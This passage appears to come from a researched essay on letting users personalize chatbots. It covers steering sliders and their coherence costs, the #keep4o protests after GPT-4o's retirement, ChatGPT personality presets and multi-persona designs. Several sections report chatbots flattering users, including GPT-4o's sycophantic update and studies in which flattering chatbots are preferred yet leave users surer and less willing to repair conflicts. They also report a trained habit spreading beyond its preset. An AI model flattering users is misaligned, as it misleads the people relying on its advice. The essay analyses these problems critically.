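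These participants wrote instructions rather than using sliders, but the eight-slider chatbot also turns its settings into instructions. One of its users could hardly imagine what all the sliders would do together, and a quarter of its participants noticed little effect when they moved them. A later study of displays is more encouraging. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that showing activations during the chat improved people's sense of how a chatbot's behaviour drifts. However, the study told participants to watch for changes in personality, which people seeking advice seldom do.

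### What strong steering costs

Activation steering can also make answers less coherent and less relevant. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impressions of Marie Curie, and used GPT-4.1 to score the replies out of 100. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question. Two models that were simply told how to behave averaged about 88 for coherence, and 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance.

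Those averages cover all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20, so they probably include settings that no sensible product would offer. The trend across strengths is more informative. The intended trait grew at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A user who pushes a slider further to get more warmth may therefore get less warmth and a worse answer. Limiting the slider to a range where the model still gives usable answers, as Bo and colleagues did, is the obvious protection, but it also limits how far users can move from the default.

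Results also varied with the type of behaviour. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for the same model) but far lower on public figures (51.4 against 89.1), where the model needs knowledge as well as the right manner. Sycophancy was among the behaviours that steering strengthened most relative to prompting.

The problem persists in newer models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested the much larger Qwen3.6-27B and found that uniform steering still made its output less coherent at higher strengths, though two more controlled methods disturbed the activations less. *Model vs. User* (2026) is the closest of these experiments to Ruth's situation, because it steers how a model trades off basic human values over a whole conversation. The model's output also deteriorated as steering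 strength increased. The study covers two trade-offs with five scenarios each. Another AI model played the user, so the study cannot show whether a person would recognize her own values in the steered advice.

### Sliders against written instructions

Users may not need sliders if prompting keeps answers coherent. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) compared prompting with sliders on the same model, Qwen3.5-4B. Its system derives sliders from the text instead of using a fixed list. It generates 30 versions of the text, looks for the main directions in which their activations differ, and has a second model name up to three of those directions. For example, a storm description produced sliders for vividness, sensory detail and dissonance.

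Sixteen people revised five short texts with sliders and the same five by typing instructions. The median effort rating was 2 out of 7 with sliders and 6 with typing, and the average time per text was 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with typing. People felt equally successful with both methods, giving each a median of 6 out of 7. Nine people said sliders gave them more control, and seven said typing did. They split evenly on which they would choose for their own writing. Those who preferred typing valued being able to say exactly what they wanted. Several asked for both, which the full system allows but the experiment did not.

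All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered dimensions they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them. One wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but could not describe how until the dissonance slider appeared. Mallavarapu and Gu interpret this as people recognizing preferences they could not put into words. Some may equally have formed the preference because they saw the slider. That does little harm in a paragraph about a storm but would matter more in advice about a parent.

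DimSteer handles style, and its way of finding sliders would be a poor fit for values. The automatic sliders can only reflect differences among texts the model already writes, so they miss values that don't vary across those texts, just as ratings do when all the replies share one value. Ruth might get a slider for warmth but none for independence. She would have to name independence herself, in DimSteer's box for custom sliders or in an ordinary prompt.

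## ChatGPT's change from one personality to several, and the limits of giving users what they like

The steering prototypes had a few dozen users each, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million when its maker, OpenAI, gave them more personalities to choose from in November 2025. Three months earlier, the company had provoked a protest by taking away a choice users already had.

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from most users' menus. TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* called the new model's tone functional and efficient, whereas GPT-4o's had been supportive and friendly. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained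 that some of these customers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

Before 12 November 2025, ChatGPT users could choose between the default personality and four presets called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. That day, OpenAI renamed the presets Cynical, Efficient, Friendly and Nerdy, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky (*GPT‑5.1*, 2025). On 19 December, it added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each of which users can turn up, turn down or leave alone, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

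OpenAI then withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Business and education customers could still use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But most users had no access to it, and 0.1% of 800 million would be 800,000 people.

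OpenAI dropped the Nerdy preset in March 2026, and in September its help page listed the default and the six other presets. The *ChatGPT release notes* for the following weeks, up to 30 October, cover the arrival of GPT-6 but mention no change to the presets.

### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for practical purposes, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten categories. One user had named their assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

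Other users objected to OpenAI deciding for them. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai used lists of phrases to test whether posts that complained about lost choice were more likely to use the language of rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of the others. There was no clear difference between the two groups in language about friendship and grief.

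Almost all of that gap comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also mentioned rights. Another 41 posts described the loss of choice explicitly but in milder terms, and only 14.6% of them mentioned rights, about the same share as among posts with no complaint about lost choice. Lai treats the jump as suggestive. The definitions also partly explain the link, because "rights language" included talk of choice and consent, although the two lists shared no phrases. The study is therefore better evidence of what protesters said than of why private annoyance became a protest.

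Wu collected far more material: 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. (A post could count towards two reasons.)

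Many of the protesters wanted more than the model's return. Among the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% wanted continued access to GPT-4o. About 21% objected to changes in how the service behaved. One such change, which OpenAI confirmed in September 2025, was that the service could switch an emotional or sensitive conversation to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. The figures for demands are less reliable than those for reasons, because Wu has so far checked only how posts were sorted by reason. In that check, which covered 200 posts, a human coder agreed moderately well with the majority of five AI models.

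Attachment may also vary between groups of users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito suggests that Japanese users are more inclined to define themselves through relationships. The method may have widened the gap, because Naito put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an unclear emotional tone were more common in Japanese.

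None of these samples represents ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, an average of about ten posts each. A search for #keep4o mostly finds people who wanted to keep the model and were willing to say so in public. It misses people who preferred GPT-5, never noticed the switch, or minded but quietly moved to another product.

The posts also cannot establish that the newer models had less empathy, as many protesters believed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on the same 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. An automated judge scored each reply out of 10. For empathy, GPT-4o averaged 8.73, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, differences that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on avoiding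 unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what they had lost, but their test conditions differed too much from ChatGPT's to show that. They used GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's service for programmers, not the GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o in the app. They also instructed every model to "be warm", which would tend to hide any difference in default warmth. The scores came from a product of the first author's company, and no human experts checked them. OpenAI seems to have taken the complaints about tone seriously, since it made GPT-5.1 warmer by default.

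The crisis scores matter more for design. In one script, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, and GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. If the judge was roughly right, people can love a model that misses signs of danger, and a user in distress is poorly placed to notice what it missed.

### What a preset changes

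A preset is mainly a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes part of the instructions for Nerdy, which told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The eight-slider chatbot worked similarly, except that its users could adjust each trait separately. OpenAI can also change the default personality by editing its instructions, as it did in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

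According to OpenAI's help page, presets do not change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. They also have little effect on code, emails and other texts a user asks for. Saved memories, custom instructions and requests during a conversation can override the presets.

The help page's sample answers differ much more in manner than in substance. In one example, a user asks whether they are overthinking because someone read their message an hour ago and has not replied. The Friendly answer begins "Probably", the Efficient one says that silence proves nothing about intent, and the Cynical one jokes that people "ghost their own laundry" for longer. All of them in effect advise the user not to read anything into the delay. The separate style settings change even less. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning down warmth makes the tone more neutral but does not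 change the answer's length or completeness.

A preset's style affects the substance of its answers to some extent. OpenAI describes Friendly as bringing out trade-offs and sometimes asking a question, and Candid as pointing out risks and gaps. If Ana and Ruth both chose Candid, both might hear about the broken nights that come with caring for a parent. But no preset starts from either woman's values, so each would have to explain hers in a message or in custom instructions. The presets resemble the insignificant variety that Kasirzadeh called value-washing, although OpenAI presents them as styles and not as sets of values.

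A preset can also affect people who never chose it. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt the Nerdy style, using a reward that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of all other responses. As the habit grew during training in answers with the Nerdy instructions, it grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI explained that training does not keep a rewarded habit confined to one setting, and that some of the affected answers then became training material for later models. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but flattery learned for one preset might spread to the default in the same way.

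### When people like what serves them badly

OpenAI bases its case for choice on research into its own users. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, published in November 2025, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that some people want direct and neutral answers, others want empathy, and most want each at different times. Many prefer a few guided options to a long list of settings, while heavy users want finer control. Simo argues that millions of versions of ChatGPT are better than one whose look and sound OpenAI decides for everyone.

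Simo also describes how this could go wrong. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might think about making him always agree with her, which would be a bad idea. OpenAI therefore has to weigh what people say they want in the moment against what they want from AI over time. Simo says a central question in the company's debates is where to draw the line, but she does not answer it.

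OpenAI had already had problems with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Research suggests that many users like such behaviour. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. In that study, sycophantic chatbots validated users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations. Users preferred these chatbots to less flattering ones and trusted them more, but the flattery made users surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

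Ghosh and colleagues cite a similar result from Sharma and colleagues. Users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them to false beliefs, or to actions against their own values, than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant. If these findings hold generally, a company that keeps whichever personality gets the best ratings will gradually move towards the one that agrees with users most.

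A user's choice of ChatGPT personality can be better evidence of her values than her ratings of its answers. If she picks Candid on a calm day, she has decided in advance to hear about the flaws in her plans, whereas a high rating may show only that one answer was pleasant to read. But she can switch to Friendly halfway through an uncomfortable conversation, and the change applies to that conversation immediately.

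One response is bounded personalization, which lets users adjust an assistant only within limits they cannot remove. ChatGPT's presets already work like this, because none of them turns off the safety rules. OpenAI sets out further limits in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. An August 2026 update, listed in the *Model Release Notes*, covered how an assistant should relate to teenagers and how it should respond to questions that rest on a false premise. A limit on false premises restricts what the assistant agrees with as well as its style, so users cannot get a mistaken belief confirmed just by choosing a friendlier voice.

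Such limits are easiest to defend where users cannot tell what is missing from an answer. Ruth can reasonably ask for advice that starts from her independence, but she would still need to know if her mother were in danger living alone. But a company could defend almost any interference by claiming to know what its users want in the long run. OpenAI enforced such a limit when it switched sensitive conversations to another model, and the protesters complained that it had overruled their choice. Telling users when a limit has overridden a setting, and why, would at least let them dispute it.

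### Several voices instead of one

Ghosh and colleagues propose changing the interface instead. Their mock-up of a multi-persona interface, one possible layout for Overton pluralism, puts a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher side by side. The user can change the number of personas and how much they differ, and can follow one line of argument while the others stay visible. The same model would typically produce all the personas.

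The proposal rests on the idea that people accept a single polished answer without much thought because it looks finished. When there are several competing answers, users have to compare them. This also makes flattery harder, because an answer that agrees with the user appears next to one that does not.

The choice of voices matters because a Skeptic and an Optimist might disagree about whether Ruth could cope with her mother at home, yet both assume that a daughter should try. Ruth would need a voice that puts independence first, and Ana would need one that puts family duty first. Ghosh and colleagues warn that personas differing in tone but not in values could reinforce a user's existing bias. They also warn that users who choose their own personas may choose only those whose disagreement they find comfortable. If the company chooses, it is again deciding which views deserve to be heard.

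Ghosh and colleagues have not tested their design on users, and the studies they cite in its favour tested other systems. In one study of 94 university students, those who used a chatbot that asked Socratic questions earned higher project scores and showed more reflective thinking, but the chatbot had a single voice. In another, AI agents with different roles produced more original ideas by discussing a task than a single agent did by playing the roles in turn. This suggests that giving one model's answers different labels may not add much variety, though the study measured the AI's ideas and not the effect on people's thinking.

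A more serious risk is that a panel of voices could be more persuasive than the chatbot it replaces, which would make it a powerful tool for a company that wanted to steer its users. Ghosh and colleagues report that in a study by Song and colleagues (2025), several AI agents together shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars and violent video games more than a single agent did. Younger people and those with less education were more susceptible.

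How far this result counts against the design depends on whether the agents agreed with one another. Ghosh and colleagues describe them in one passage as having "distinct stances" and in another as homogeneous. If they all took the same side, the result looks like ordinary group pressure, and a panel whose members disagreed might avoid it. If they took different sides and still moved people further than one agent could, a variety of views is not much of a safeguard.

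People may not want a panel. According to Simo, OpenAI's research found that most users want one assistant that adapts its tone, not several personas. The work on sycophancy is a reason not to settle the question by this preference alone. A fair test would be to show some people opposing voices and others the same arguments in a single answer, then ask both groups some weeks later whether they still stood by their decisions.
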